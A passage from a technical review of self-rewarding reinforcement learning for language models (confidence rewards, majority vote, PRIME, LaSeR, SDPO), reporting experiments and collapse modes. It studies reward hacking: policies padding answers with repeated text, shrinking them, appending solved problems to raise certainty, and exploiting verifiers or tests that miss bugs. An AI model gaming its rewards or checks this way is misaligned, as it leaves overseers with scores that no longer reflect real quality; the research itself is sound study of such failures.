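Rewarding self-certainty gave scores close to those from rewarding correct answers in every row, but some of the gain must come from format. Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 0.2% of the school maths problems in GSM8K before training and 71.1% after 58 steps. It can hardly have learned arithmetic that fast from its own confidence. Zhao and colleagues report that the model at first answered chat prompts with repetitive nonsense, and that training mostly stopped this. According to He and colleagues, *No Free Lunch* (2025) also traces the early gains from confidence rewards to learning the right output format.

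Still, the reward did contribute something. When Zhao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B random rewards instead, its performance fell sharply.

Training on maths with self-certainty also raised the 3-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 9.3% to 15.3%, while training on the correct answers left it at 8.5%. This gain depended on the KL penalty. The score was 8.1% without a penalty and 9.0% with a very weak one. The penalty made little difference on the maths tests.

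Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, report gains from even less training. Their method, RLSC, maximises the average probability of the model's own answers, which equals Σ π(y|x)², the chance that two samples are identical. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 10 or 20 steps on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, a maths competition, with 16 samples per question. Accuracy rose from 51.4% to 72.6% on MATH500 and from 13.3% to 26.7% on AIME 2024 itself. But they say that the original model "often fails to function properly" in their evaluation, so format may again account for much of the gain. A smaller model's accuracy on the GPQA science questions fell from 19.2% to 15.8%.

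It's also unclear how much the confidence reward mattered. The loss weights each sample by its probability plus a constant, and Li and colleagues recommend values such as 0.1 for the constant. If every token in a 100-token solution has a probability of 0.9, the whole solution has a probability of about 0.00003. The constant would then make up almost all of the weight, and the policy would be trained to imitate its own samples about equally, regardless of their probability.

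The paper's main example of better reasoning is also odd. The problem in the printed prompt is to find the smallest value of a for which a graph meets one particular line at least twice. The trained model's solution, which the paper marks as correct, finds the largest value of a for which the graph meets every horizontal line. Either the paper misprints the prompt, or the model answered a different question.

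### The gains disappear in longer runs

Zhao et al. ended their main runs after one pass over the problems, which took 58 to 117 steps. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 maths problems, with 64 problems per step and eight samples per problem. They used GRPO without a KL penalty and tested the model on three sets of competition problems.

With the majority vote as the reward, the model at first matched or beat one trained on the correct answers. Later, its samples agreed more and more while its test accuracy fell. He et al. then varied the sampling temperature, the size of each update, the KL penalty and the number of samples for all five rewards. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. When they combined the most stable choices for the majority vote, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes over the data.

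The collapse came sooner, within 20 steps, when the team split each batch into single-problem updates, because most of the updates then used rewards from an outdated policy. It also came sooner, within 180 steps, when the team used 32 samples per vote instead of eight. A KL penalty delayed it by only about 40 steps.

He and colleagues describe the rise and fall as universal, but in their own experiments self-certainty neither collapsed nor improved much within one pass over the data, regardless of the number of samples. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that self-certainty was more stable than the alternatives, and suggests that Zhao and colleagues' large gains depended partly on starting with models that had trouble with the chat format.

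Whether and when training failed depended heavily on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, but a version of the Qwen model that had already been trained on worked reasoning stayed stable throughout. In two comparisons, the larger model collapsed sooner. Qwen3-4B collapsed before Qwen3-1.7B, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama-based model collapsed about 40 steps before its 3-billion-parameter counterpart. These rewards may therefore be less stable on leading models, though the evidence is only two comparisons, both among small models.

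### Three ways to fail

He and colleagues tracked label accuracy, the share of training prompts on which the answer that the reward favours is correct. For the majority vote, this is the most common answer, and for the other rewards it is the answer with the highest score. The rewards failed in different ways:

- **Gradual decline.** With self-certainty and the majority vote, label accuracy stayed higher than with the other rewards, and test accuracy fell slowly.
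- **Very short answers.** With the probability reward, the model grew more confident while its answers shrank until they were too brief to be useful.
- **Repetition.** With token entropy and average log-probability, the model padded its answers with repeated text.

Rewarding a model for the total probability of its answer favors short answers, because every extra token multiplies that probability by a number below 1. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 50-token answer gets about 190 times the reward of a 100-token answer. Averaging the log-probability over tokens removes this advantage but rewards padding, because a model can predict repeated text almost perfectly. If a 100-token answer has an average log-probability of −0.5, adding 100 repeated tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, raises the average to −0.26 without improving the answer.

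Zhao and colleagues saw the same failures. With the token-entropy reward, Qwen2.5-1.5B came to write the same character in response to every prompt. Rewarding plain log-probability made Qwen2.5-3B's answers shrink sharply, and dividing that reward by answer length made Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers too long.

Self-certainty is also an average, and a policy can exploit it in a similar way. When Zhao and colleagues computed it with a frozen copy of the starting model, the policy learned by about step 100 to append an already-solved problem to its answer. This raised the average certainty, but accuracy collapsed. When the scorer changed along with the policy, training stayed stable. Freezing the scorer is therefore not a general remedy, although Self-Rewarding PPO used a frozen scorer with some success.

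Even when the scorer was updated during training, the method did not always work. Qwen2.5-7B improved briefly and then got worse, until Zhao and colleagues cut the learning rate to a third of its original value. The method could not raise Llama-3.2-3B-Base's accuracy from near zero.

### Training on single problems

To test whether rewarding confidence corrects a model's mistakes, He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 maths problems, with average log-probability as the reward. After 100 passes, the model's most likely answer had changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model kept its original answer and became more confident in it, as sharpening predicts.

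Effects on other problems are harder to predict. He and colleagues chose six problems on which the highest-scoring sample was usually wrong, and trained on each separately. On two problems outside the training set, the model's answers changed from wrong to right. The same two had improved in the first experiment, so their answers were probably easy to change. Still, the result shows that training on a wrong answer to one question can improve the answer to another.

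Rewarding agreement with the majority vote can have a similar effect. He et al. trained Qwen2.5-Math models on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, without the answers. The 7-billion-parameter model reached an average accuracy of 68.1%, while a majority vote over 1,024 samples from the original model was right 50.8% of the time. Training could not have beaten that vote if it had only sharpened the model's answers to each question separately, so the model must have learned something on some questions that helped it with others, whether better reasoning or a more reliable format.

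### When the training is safe

The number of problems mattered most. He et al. trained on random subsets of DAPO-17k for 600 steps each, using the majority vote. The model stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems on three random seeds, the 32-problem runs never collapsed and the 512-problem runs always did.

Their explanation is that a small set changes the policy's behaviour only locally. The KL divergence from the starting model reached 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. Another possible reason is that training on a small set stops by itself. Once all eight samples for a problem agree, they all get the same reward, and GRPO has no difference in reward to learn from. With 32 problems, the samples soon agree on every problem, whereas a large set keeps supplying problems on which they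 still disagree.

He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which its original majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, none of the labels were correct, but the model's results on two other sets of competition problems had improved. The gains therefore can't have come from correct labels on the training problems, so better scores are poor evidence that the reward identified good answers.

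He et al. recommend confidence rewards for test-time training, in which a developer adapts a model to the questions it has to answer. This improved accuracy on AIME 2024 and, without a collapse, on the 40 problems of AMC 2023, another competition.

He and colleagues also use the collapse to test which models are worth training. A model's collapse step is the point at which its reward accuracy falls below 1%. Reward accuracy is the share of samples for which the majority vote gives the same reward as the correct answer would. Across seven models, a later collapse correlated with larger gains from ordinary reinforcement learning, and measuring the collapse step took 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. But three of the models collapsed within 22 steps and the other four after at least 112, so the correlation may mainly reflect the difference between these two groups. He and colleagues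 say that the test needs no correct answers, but measuring reward accuracy does require them, even though the training does not.

For longer training, He and colleagues had more success with self-verification, in which the model checks its own solutions in response to a second prompt. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver must write an arithmetic expression equal to a target number, because checking a solution is much easier than finding one. Self-verification clearly outperformed average log-probability. Reward accuracy dipped at about step 200, when the policy began to exploit the verifier, but it recovered and stayed above 50%. The base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, while the instruction-tuned version succeeded with both.

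### What the theorems guarantee

He and colleagues explain the rise and fall with a theorem about the majority vote. It assumes that the majority answer to a prompt never changes and that every update makes this answer more probable. Its probability then approaches 1. They tested both assumptions by training on four problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per step. The majority answer never changed, and its share rose from 7–15% to about 99% within 50 steps.

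The first assumption fails in the runs that collapse. When the majority answer to a prompt is right, every sample gets the correct reward, so reward accuracy can fall below 1% only if the majority is wrong on more than 99% of prompts. The original models' majority answers were right on more than 1% of prompts, so some of them must have changed from right to wrong during training. The theorem can therefore explain why samples come to agree and why accuracy rises at first, but not why accuracy later collapses. For that to happen, updates on some prompts must change the answers to others, which the theorem leaves out.

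Huang and colleagues ask how many samples a model needs to sharpen itself. They count a model as sharpened if, on nearly all prompts, it gives nearly all its probability to the answer that was most likely under the original model. This can be useful because generating an answer word by word can miss the most likely one. Suppose the first word is "A" with probability 0.6, followed by either of two equally likely endings, or "B" with probability 0.4, followed by only one possible ending. Always taking the most likely next word gives an answer with probability 0.3, although the answer starting with "B" has probability 0.4. This training can make that answer easy to reach, but as Huang and colleagues stress, it can't add information that the model lacks.

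They prove guarantees for two methods. One samples many answers, keeps the most probable and trains the model to imitate it. It needs more samples when the top answer is rarer, and its proof assumes that the network can represent the resulting distribution. The other method is a variant of DPO. Its proof assumes that the network can represent the sharpened policy, that the top answer is more probable than every other by a minimum margin, that no policy under consideration differs too much from the original, and that β is very small.

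Neither team running the failed experiments measured the margin or tested whether the network could represent the target. The margin is probably tiny for long answers, since replacing one word with a synonym often barely changes the probability of the text. The runs by He and colleagues also differ from the theory because they use no KL penalty and recompute the reward as the policy changes, whereas Huang and colleagues keep the scorer fixed.

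Fu and colleagues do allow the scorer to change. They assume that the network can represent the optimal policy in every round, that β shrinks as the number of samples grows, and that the top answer always keeps a minimum probability c and a minimum lead γ in log-probability. After T rounds with n pairs each, the share of prompts on which the top answer has a probability of at most 1 − δ is then, up to logarithmic factors and constants, no more than

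(1/(γδ√n)) · [1/√c + √κ₀/(1 + √(nc))^((T−1)/2)]

Here κ₀ is the measure of the starting model's uncertainty from the previous section, the average of 1/p, where p is the probability of the model's top answer. Its influence shrinks with every round, but Fu and colleagues define c as the lowest probability of any top answer in any round, including the start. So κ₀ can't exceed 1/c, which means the second term is never larger than the first, and any number of rounds can reduce this bound by no more than half.

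The first term is also large for long answers. If each of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.9, then 1/√c is about 194. If γ is 0.1 and δ is 0.5, reducing the bound to 10% would take about 1.5 billion pairs per round, ignoring the omitted factors. Real loops may do much better, for reasons this proof doesn't cover.

Huang and colleagues' guarantees, like Fu and colleagues', don't require the model's most likely answer to be correct. Huang and colleagues do offer some evidence that it often is. On MATH, correct solutions from the small model Phi-3.5-Mini tended to be more probable than wrong ones. But both teams' theorems use log-probability as the reward, which is what made Qwen2.5-3B's answers collapse in length. A model that answered every question with the same few words could satisfy the theorems, provided that those words were the original model's most likely answer to each question.

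## Bringing outside information into the ratio

Developers can give a policy information that its own confidence doesn't reflect and still use a log-ratio as the score. They can train the ratio on answers that a program has checked. They can also show the model feedback or a known solution, and compare the probabilities it gives an answer with and without that text.

### Step scores from a final verdict

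A process reward model scores each step of a solution rather than only the whole solution. Training one normally requires a label for every step, and those labels take a lot of work to produce. Math-Shepherd, a well-known automatic method, labels a step by sampling eight continuations from it and checking whether they reach the right answer, so a ten-step solution needs 80 extra samples.

In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) get step scores from one label per solution. They train a copy of a language model as a scorer, with the original model as the reference policy. Training makes the scorer's log-ratio reward, r, high for solutions with a correct final answer and low for the rest. The loss can be DPO on pairs of one correct and one wrong solution, or cross-entropy, which needs no pairs because it treats σ(r) as the probability that a single solution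 is correct.

To score an unfinished solution, they add up the log-ratios of its tokens so far. This works because a model's probability for a beginning is the sum of its probabilities for all the ways to finish it. It follows that

score after t tokens = β log E[exp(r/β)]

where E averages over the ways the reference policy might finish the solution from that point. The score of a step is the change in this quantity.

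The result lies between the average reward of the possible endings and the reward of the best one, and it is close to the best when β is small. Suppose every correct solution has a reward 1 higher than every wrong one, and β is 0.05, the value Yuan and colleagues used. A beginning that the reference policy would complete correctly only 1% of the time then scores just 0.23 less than one that it always completes correctly. A step lowers the score by much more than that only if it makes success nearly impossible.

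The formula holds for any two language models, trained or not. It guarantees that the step scores are consistent with the scores of complete solutions, including the many that training never sampled. If the scores of those unsampled solutions are wrong, the step scores are wrong too.

The outcome labels don't make the score's absolute level reliable either, because that level still depends on how often the reference policy is right. If the reference policy is right 45% of the time and β is 0.05, its correct solutions can have an average score of at most 0.04, which corresponds to a 51% chance of being correct under the cross-entropy loss. The scorer can therefore separate right from wrong mainly by lowering the scores of wrong solutions.

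Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 33,000 maths problems with eight solutions each. They used it to pick the best of 64 solutions to each problem in MATH-500, judging each solution by its lowest-scoring step. The table gives the accuracy of the chosen solutions. The raw-probability column uses Llama's own probabilities, with no reference policy and no training on outcomes.

| Model writing the solutions | Average sample | Raw probability | Log-ratio, DPO | Log-ratio, cross-entropy | Math-Shepherd |
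|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 9.6% | 18.4% | 28.8% | 28.0% | 26.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.6% | 52.2% | 57.0% | 53.0% | 52.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 63.2% | 71.0% | 72.2% | 67.2% | 68.8% |

The outcome labels helped most with the weakest writer. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the DPO scorer was only about 1 percentage point better than the probabilities of an untrained Llama, and the cross-entropy scorer was worse. Averaged over all settings, the cross-entropy scorer also did worse than a simple majority vote, but weighting the votes by its scores did better than either.

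The DPO scorer's main advantage over Math-Shepherd is that it took about 1/39 as much computation. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels to the DPO scorer changed average accuracy by less than half a point. Yuan and colleagues caution that those labels were noisy, so better ones might still help.

Training a model as a scorer usually made it worse at solving problems itself. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 45.2% to 25.8% after DPO and to 28.6% after cross-entropy training. The only variant whose accuracy improved, to 46.6%, was the worst scorer. A developer who wants a good ratio of this kind may therefore need a separate model to compute it, which removes part of the appeal of a built-in overseer.

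### Updating the scorer during training

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses these scores to train a policy. Its method, PRIME, starts with three identical copies of a model, which serve as the policy, the scorer and the reference policy. At each step, the policy writes four answers to each of 256 prompts. A program compares maths answers with the known solution and runs tests on code. PRIME drops prompts that are too easy or too hard, scores every token in the remaining answers by the scorer's log-ratio, and trains the scorer on the program's results. The policy learns from both the token scores and the program's results.

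The scorer starts out identical to the reference policy, so at first every token scores zero. It then learns only from verdicts on answers that the policy has just written.

After 240 steps, the policy trained with PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven maths and coding benchmarks, up from 28.8%. Reinforcement learning on the verdicts alone reached 36.9%. Both runs had the same outside information, so the extra 4 points came from how PRIME used it. PRIME also needed only 40% as many steps to reach the same reward on the training prompts. Each step took about 28% longer, so training was about twice as fast overall. Its benchmark scores rose less steadily, averaging 36.8% at step 80 and 36.5% at step 160 before it pulled ahead.

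It's unclear how much of the gain came from scoring individual tokens. Without discounting, PRIME credits each token with the outcome plus the scores of that token and all later ones. Cui and colleagues also tried subtracting the scores of all earlier tokens from the outcome, which uses the ratio as an estimate of value. This worked much less well, and they conclude that the ratio is better used as a reward. But the two formulas differ only by the answer's total score, which is the same for every token. The comparison therefore suggests that the total score was useful, but doesn't show whether dividing it among tokens helped.

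Adding up token scores is also risky. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a method called PURE, whose developers argue that summing imperfect step rewards amplifies their errors and that a policy can exploit steps that score too highly.

PRIME counters such exploitation by continually updating the scorer. To test whether this is necessary, Cui and colleagues trained another scorer in advance on 500,000 additional answers from Llama and Qwen models, then froze it. The frozen scorer was highly accurate at first in telling the policy's correct answers from its wrong ones, but its accuracy fell steadily as the policy changed, while the accuracy of the updated scorers rose. The policy trained with the frozen scorer also did worse.

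More surprisingly, the scorer with no earlier training in scoring worked better than the pretrained one, even when both were updated. Cui and colleagues suggest that training a scorer only on the policy's own answers reduces the mismatch between its training data and the answers it scores. The frozen ratio in Self-Rewarding PPO still helped, perhaps because the policy did not change enough in those short runs to make the scorer unreliable.

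### One token for the verdict

PRIME's policy can use the scorer at test time only if the developer keeps it running. *LaSeR* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the score in the policy itself. The ratio of the whole answer is unsuitable because it has a length bias, and wrong solutions to reasoning problems are usually longer than correct ones.

LaSeR therefore uses a single token. It picks one that the model never needs for text, such as the token that marks the start of an image, and looks at its probability immediately after the answer ends. The score is

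s = β log[π(token|x,y)/π_ref(token|x,y)]

Training adds a squared-error loss that pulls s towards 1 if the program accepts the answer and towards 0 if it does not. The token's log-probability under the reference policy is about −23 whatever the answer, so LaSeR replaces it with that constant. With β at 0.1, a score of 1 corresponds to a log-probability of −13 under the policy being trained. The token's probability only has to rise from about 1 in 10 billion to about 1 in 440,000, which hardly affects what the model writes.

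This removes two problems of the usual log-ratio reward. The missing term Z is almost exactly 1 because the token is so rare, so a score of 0.5 can serve as the threshold for every prompt. The score also depends on the answer only through the model's representation of it, as in the generative verifier that Razin and colleagues tested. But LaSeR keeps little of the original idea of reading a reward from what training changed, because it trains the model to predict a verdict and uses a log-probability to report the prediction.

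Yang and colleagues trained three models on maths problems. The table gives average accuracy at solving benchmark problems and at judging the model's own solutions. The judging score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on correct and on wrong solutions. The models with ordinary training judged their solutions when prompted.

| Starting model | Solving, ordinary training | Solving, LaSeR | Judging, ordinary training | Judging, LaSeR |
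|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 30.8% | 32.8% | 51.0% | 72.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.8% | 42.7% | 49.2% | 79.6% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | 45.0% | 45.5% | 38.8% | 77.6% |

The models improved far more at judging solutions than at solving problems. For the last model, LaSeR scored 77.6%, close to the 76.8% of a separate reward model with 72 billion parameters. An explicit reward model built from the same 7-billion-parameter starting model, with 500,000 labelled solutions, reached 78.9%. LaSeR's advantage is again that it needs only one extra token per answer.

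These figures mix easy and hard problems, so a score can do well by being lower on problems the model tends to get wrong. If scores followed normal distributions, 77.6% would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.86. But among solutions to the same problem, which are what best-of-N compares, a correct one outscored a wrong one only 72% of the time.

The score was not good enough to replace the program that checks answers. Yang and colleagues started from a checkpoint with a trained score, removed the program's results from the policy's reward, and used them only to update the score. Training collapsed after another 60 steps. In the main experiments, the score contributed 10% of the training signal.

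It was also weaker outside maths. On general questions, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model judged the answers, correct solutions outscored wrong ones 61% of the time on MMLU-Pro and 58% on GPQA-Diamond. Adding the score to the policy's reward made performance worse. Yang and colleagues suspect this was because the policy reasons less well in these subjects and the small judge made errors.

### A teacher with the same weights

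A verdict of right or wrong carries little information. If a program fails, the error message may also name the line and the kind of mistake. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use such messages through a self-teacher, which is the policy's own weights run with extra information in the prompt. Their method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), works as follows:

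1. The policy, called the student, writes several answers to a question.
2. The environment returns feedback on each answer, such as an error message or a failed test.
3. A new prompt for the self-teacher contains the question, the feedback, an instruction to solve the question correctly and, if one exists, a successful attempt from the same batch.
4. The self-teacher assigns probabilities to the tokens of the student's original answer, without writing anything new.
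5. Training moves the student's probabilities at each position towards the self-teacher's.

With f for the added information, the training signal for a token is

log[π(token|x,f,text so far)/π(token|x,text so far)]

This is a log-ratio between two prompts instead of two checkpoints. It is positive for tokens that the feedback makes more likely and negative for those it makes less likely. SDPO computes it at each position for the student's 100 most likely tokens, not just the one the student generated.

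In one example, Qwen3-8B is asked for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and it writes code that includes n. The feedback is an instruction not to include n. The self-teacher's probabilities then drop where the code sets the end of the range and stay almost unchanged elsewhere, although the feedback contains no corrected code.

Hübotter and colleagues compared SDPO with an improved version of GRPO on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 27.9% to 48.8% with SDPO and to 41.2% with GRPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. Both methods were trained and tested on the same 131 problems, and half of the tests used for the final score had also supplied feedback during training. The results therefore measure how well the model learned to solve these problems and are little evidence of how it would do on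 new ones.

SDPO also works when the environment returns only a verdict, by using successful attempts as feedback for failed ones. Hübotter and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 70.2% for SDPO and 66.6% for GRPO on separate test questions from four science subjects and a tool-use task. Most of this lead comes from Olmo3-7B-Instruct in chemistry, where it reached 80.0% with SDPO and 56.7% with GRPO. SDPO led by an average of about 1 point over the other nine combinations of model and task, and it trailed GRPO in biology with both models.

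Two ablations help explain the coding gains. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged the token signals into one number per answer, SDPO still beat GRPO, so part of the benefit came from the feedback's content. Scoring tokens individually increased the gain. The best feedback combined the environment's output with a successful attempt, which gave 48.3% after 60 steps, compared with 39.9% for the output alone and 42.6% for the attempt alone.

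The self-teacher has to be good at using feedback. SDPO outperformed GRPO by a large margin with the bigger Qwen3 models and slightly with the smaller ones, but did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B. The self-teacher also has to change slowly. When it used the student's latest weights, training eventually diverged and accuracy peaked at 36.1%. Freezing the self-teacher gave 48.8%, and a slow moving average of the student's weights gave 49.3%.

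### The self-teacher under Bayes' rule

The summed log-ratio has a simple meaning if the model is coherent. Here, that means that its probabilities for the answer y and the added information f come from one joint distribution, so they fit together whichever text comes first. Bayes' rule then gives

log[π(y|x,f)/π(y|x)] = log[π(f|x,y)/π(f|x)]

The left side is the sum of the token signals over the student's answer. The right side measures how much reading the answer raises the model's expectation of f. Suppose f states that the correct result is 42. If the model assigns that statement a probability of 30% before reading the answer and 60% afterwards, the answer scores log 2, or about +0.69. Each token's signal is the change in the log of that expectation when the model reads the token.

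The correct result comes from outside, but the model itself estimates whether a line of algebra makes 42 more likely. If it gets the algebra wrong, it may lower the score of a valid step, and supplying the result doesn't necessarily correct the error.

This ratio removes one bias of the ordinary log-ratio reward, which gives the student a positive average score simply for writing answers to which it assigns high probability. The student's own probability is now in the denominator, so the average score over its answers is −KL(π(·|x) ‖ π(·|x,f)), which is zero or less.

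Error messages are a harder case. Suppose a policy writes a sound program half the time and a buggy one half the time, and only the buggy one can cause a division by zero. A coherent model told that the program it is about to write caused that error should expect the buggy one. The buggy program's probability doubles and its score is +0.69, so training on this score would reinforce the bug. SDPO's prompt avoids this by presenting the message as feedback on an earlier failed attempt and asking for a correct solution. The signal is useful only if the model interprets that request as intended.

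Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *OPPO*, use the Bayes reading to decide how much each token should count. Let V be the chance that the answer will turn out correct, given the text so far. After each new token, Bayes' rule updates the odds of success:

V_new/(1 − V_new) = V/(1 − V) · P(token|success)/P(token|failure)

The token's credit is V_new − V. Over a whole answer, these credits add up to the outcome (1 or 0) minus the chance of success at the start. For small changes, the credit is roughly V(1 − V) times the log of the last fraction. The same evidence therefore counts about five times as much when V is 50% as when it is 5%, because V can't fall much further when it is already near zero.

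Neither probability in the fraction is directly available. OPPO replaces the token's probability in successful solutions with the model's probability when the correct answer is in the prompt, and its probability in failed solutions with the model's ordinary probability. The second substitution is crude because the ordinary probability reflects successes as well as failures. If V is 50% and a token has a probability of 0.6 in successful solutions and 0.2 in failed ones, its ordinary probability is 0.4. The true update raises V to 75%, but OPPO's raises it only to 60%.

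According to Li and colleagues' analysis, the policy is also the least accurate choice of scorer, and a stronger separate model reduces the error. Their main reported gains, including up to 5.2 points on AIME 2024, came from using such a model. In that version, both the fact and its interpretation come from outside the policy. With either scorer, the checker's verdict determines whether training reinforces an answer, and the ratio only divides the credit among the answer's tokens.

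### Hints that teach the wrong habits

A hint changes how a model writes as well as which answer it favours. Kim, Luo and colleagues measured this in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026), using 100 maths problems and a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They counted uses of ten words that often express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check".

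| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Average length (tokens) | Words of doubt per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Full solution with reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

A model that has the full solution doesn't need to stop and reconsider, so the self-teacher lowers the probability of words like "wait" on almost any problem, whether or not the student was about to make a mistake. This part of the signal reflects the presence of a solution more than the content of the particular problem. But the student doesn't have the solution and may need to stop and check its work.

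Kim and colleagues tested the effect by training the model on 800 of its own correct answers. Training on answers written without a hint lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 54.8% to 51.0%. Training on answers written with the full solution in view lowered it to 20.2%, and lowered accuracy on MATH500 from 92.2% to 65.5%. All the training answers were correct, so checking their final answers would not have revealed the problem.

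SDPO had a similar effect. When the same model was trained with SDPO on about 14,000 maths problems, with full solutions as the hint, its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by about 40%, while GRPO raised it from 54.7% to 56.0%. Removing the reasoning from the hint made the drop in accuracy smaller. To test whether the loss of words of doubt was a cause, Kim and colleagues penalised those ten words during GRPO training. Answers again became shorter and less accurate, though less so than with SDPO. Penalising ten other common words might also have done some harm.

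*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) also found a drop in accuracy after training Qwen2.5-7B on its own correct answers with expressions of doubt removed. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 13.3% to 6.7%, but this is a difference of only two questions on a 30-question test.

These findings seem to contradict those of Hübotter and colleagues, who reported shorter answers and higher accuracy. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how varied the problems were. The chemistry dataset has only six main types of question, and the LiveCodeBench runs tested the model on its training problems. When Kim and colleagues varied the number of maths problems, SDPO learned quickly with up to 128 and shortened answers by as much as a factor of eight. With 512, it fell behind GRPO even on the training problems.

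SDPO harmed performance on unfamiliar problems most when the training set was smallest. By contrast, He and colleagues found that small training sets kept training with confidence rewards stable.

The two groups also disagree about updating the self-teacher. In maths, Kim and colleagues found that updating it even slowly, as a moving average of the student, made the damage worse, because a more confident student becomes a more confident teacher. Hübotter and colleagues found that a moving average helped slightly on code, but theirs moved at a fifth of the speed, so the speed may matter as well as the subject.

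### If the outcome check is wrong

All these methods rely on something outside the policy, but they leave different judgements to the model.

| Method | Needed from outside | Left to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome-trained ratio | A verdict on each training answer, collected once | Which steps led to the verdict, and how to score new kinds of answer |
| PRIME | A verdict on every answer sampled during training | Which tokens led to the verdict |
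| LaSeR | A verdict on every answer sampled during training | Predicting the verdict on new answers |
| SDPO | Error messages, test results or verdicts | What the feedback implies for each token |
| OPPO | The correct result and a verdict on each answer | Which tokens made success more likely |

Random errors in the verdicts do limited harm. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and a random 10% of the wrong ones. If the policy is right 30% of the time, 19% of the accepted answers are wrong. But a scorer can't predict which wrong answers will be accepted, so with enough data it still ranks correct answers first.

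Consistent errors, such as a bug that the tests never catch, are worse because the scorer learns them, and updating it doesn't help. PRIME's updates stop the policy from exploiting the scorer, but they also keep the scorer in agreement with the checker, including on any new trick the policy finds for passing the tests. The scorer's measured accuracy would stay high because the same checker supplies the labels used to measure it.

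Checking only the final result also misses bad reasoning. The step scores estimate whether a solution will end in the right result, so an invalid step scores well if it usually leads to the right one.

SDPO can turn such an accident into an example for the policy to imitate. On a question with four options, a policy that guesses at random has a 90% chance of getting at least one of eight attempts right. SDPO puts a lucky attempt into the self-teacher's prompt, labelled as a correct solution, and trains the policy to shift its failed attempts towards it. A capable self-teacher might detect the unsound reasoning and give the attempt less weight, but that depends on what the policy has already learned. Otherwise, finding the error requires a check that training did not use, such as new tests or a person who reads some of the accepted answers.
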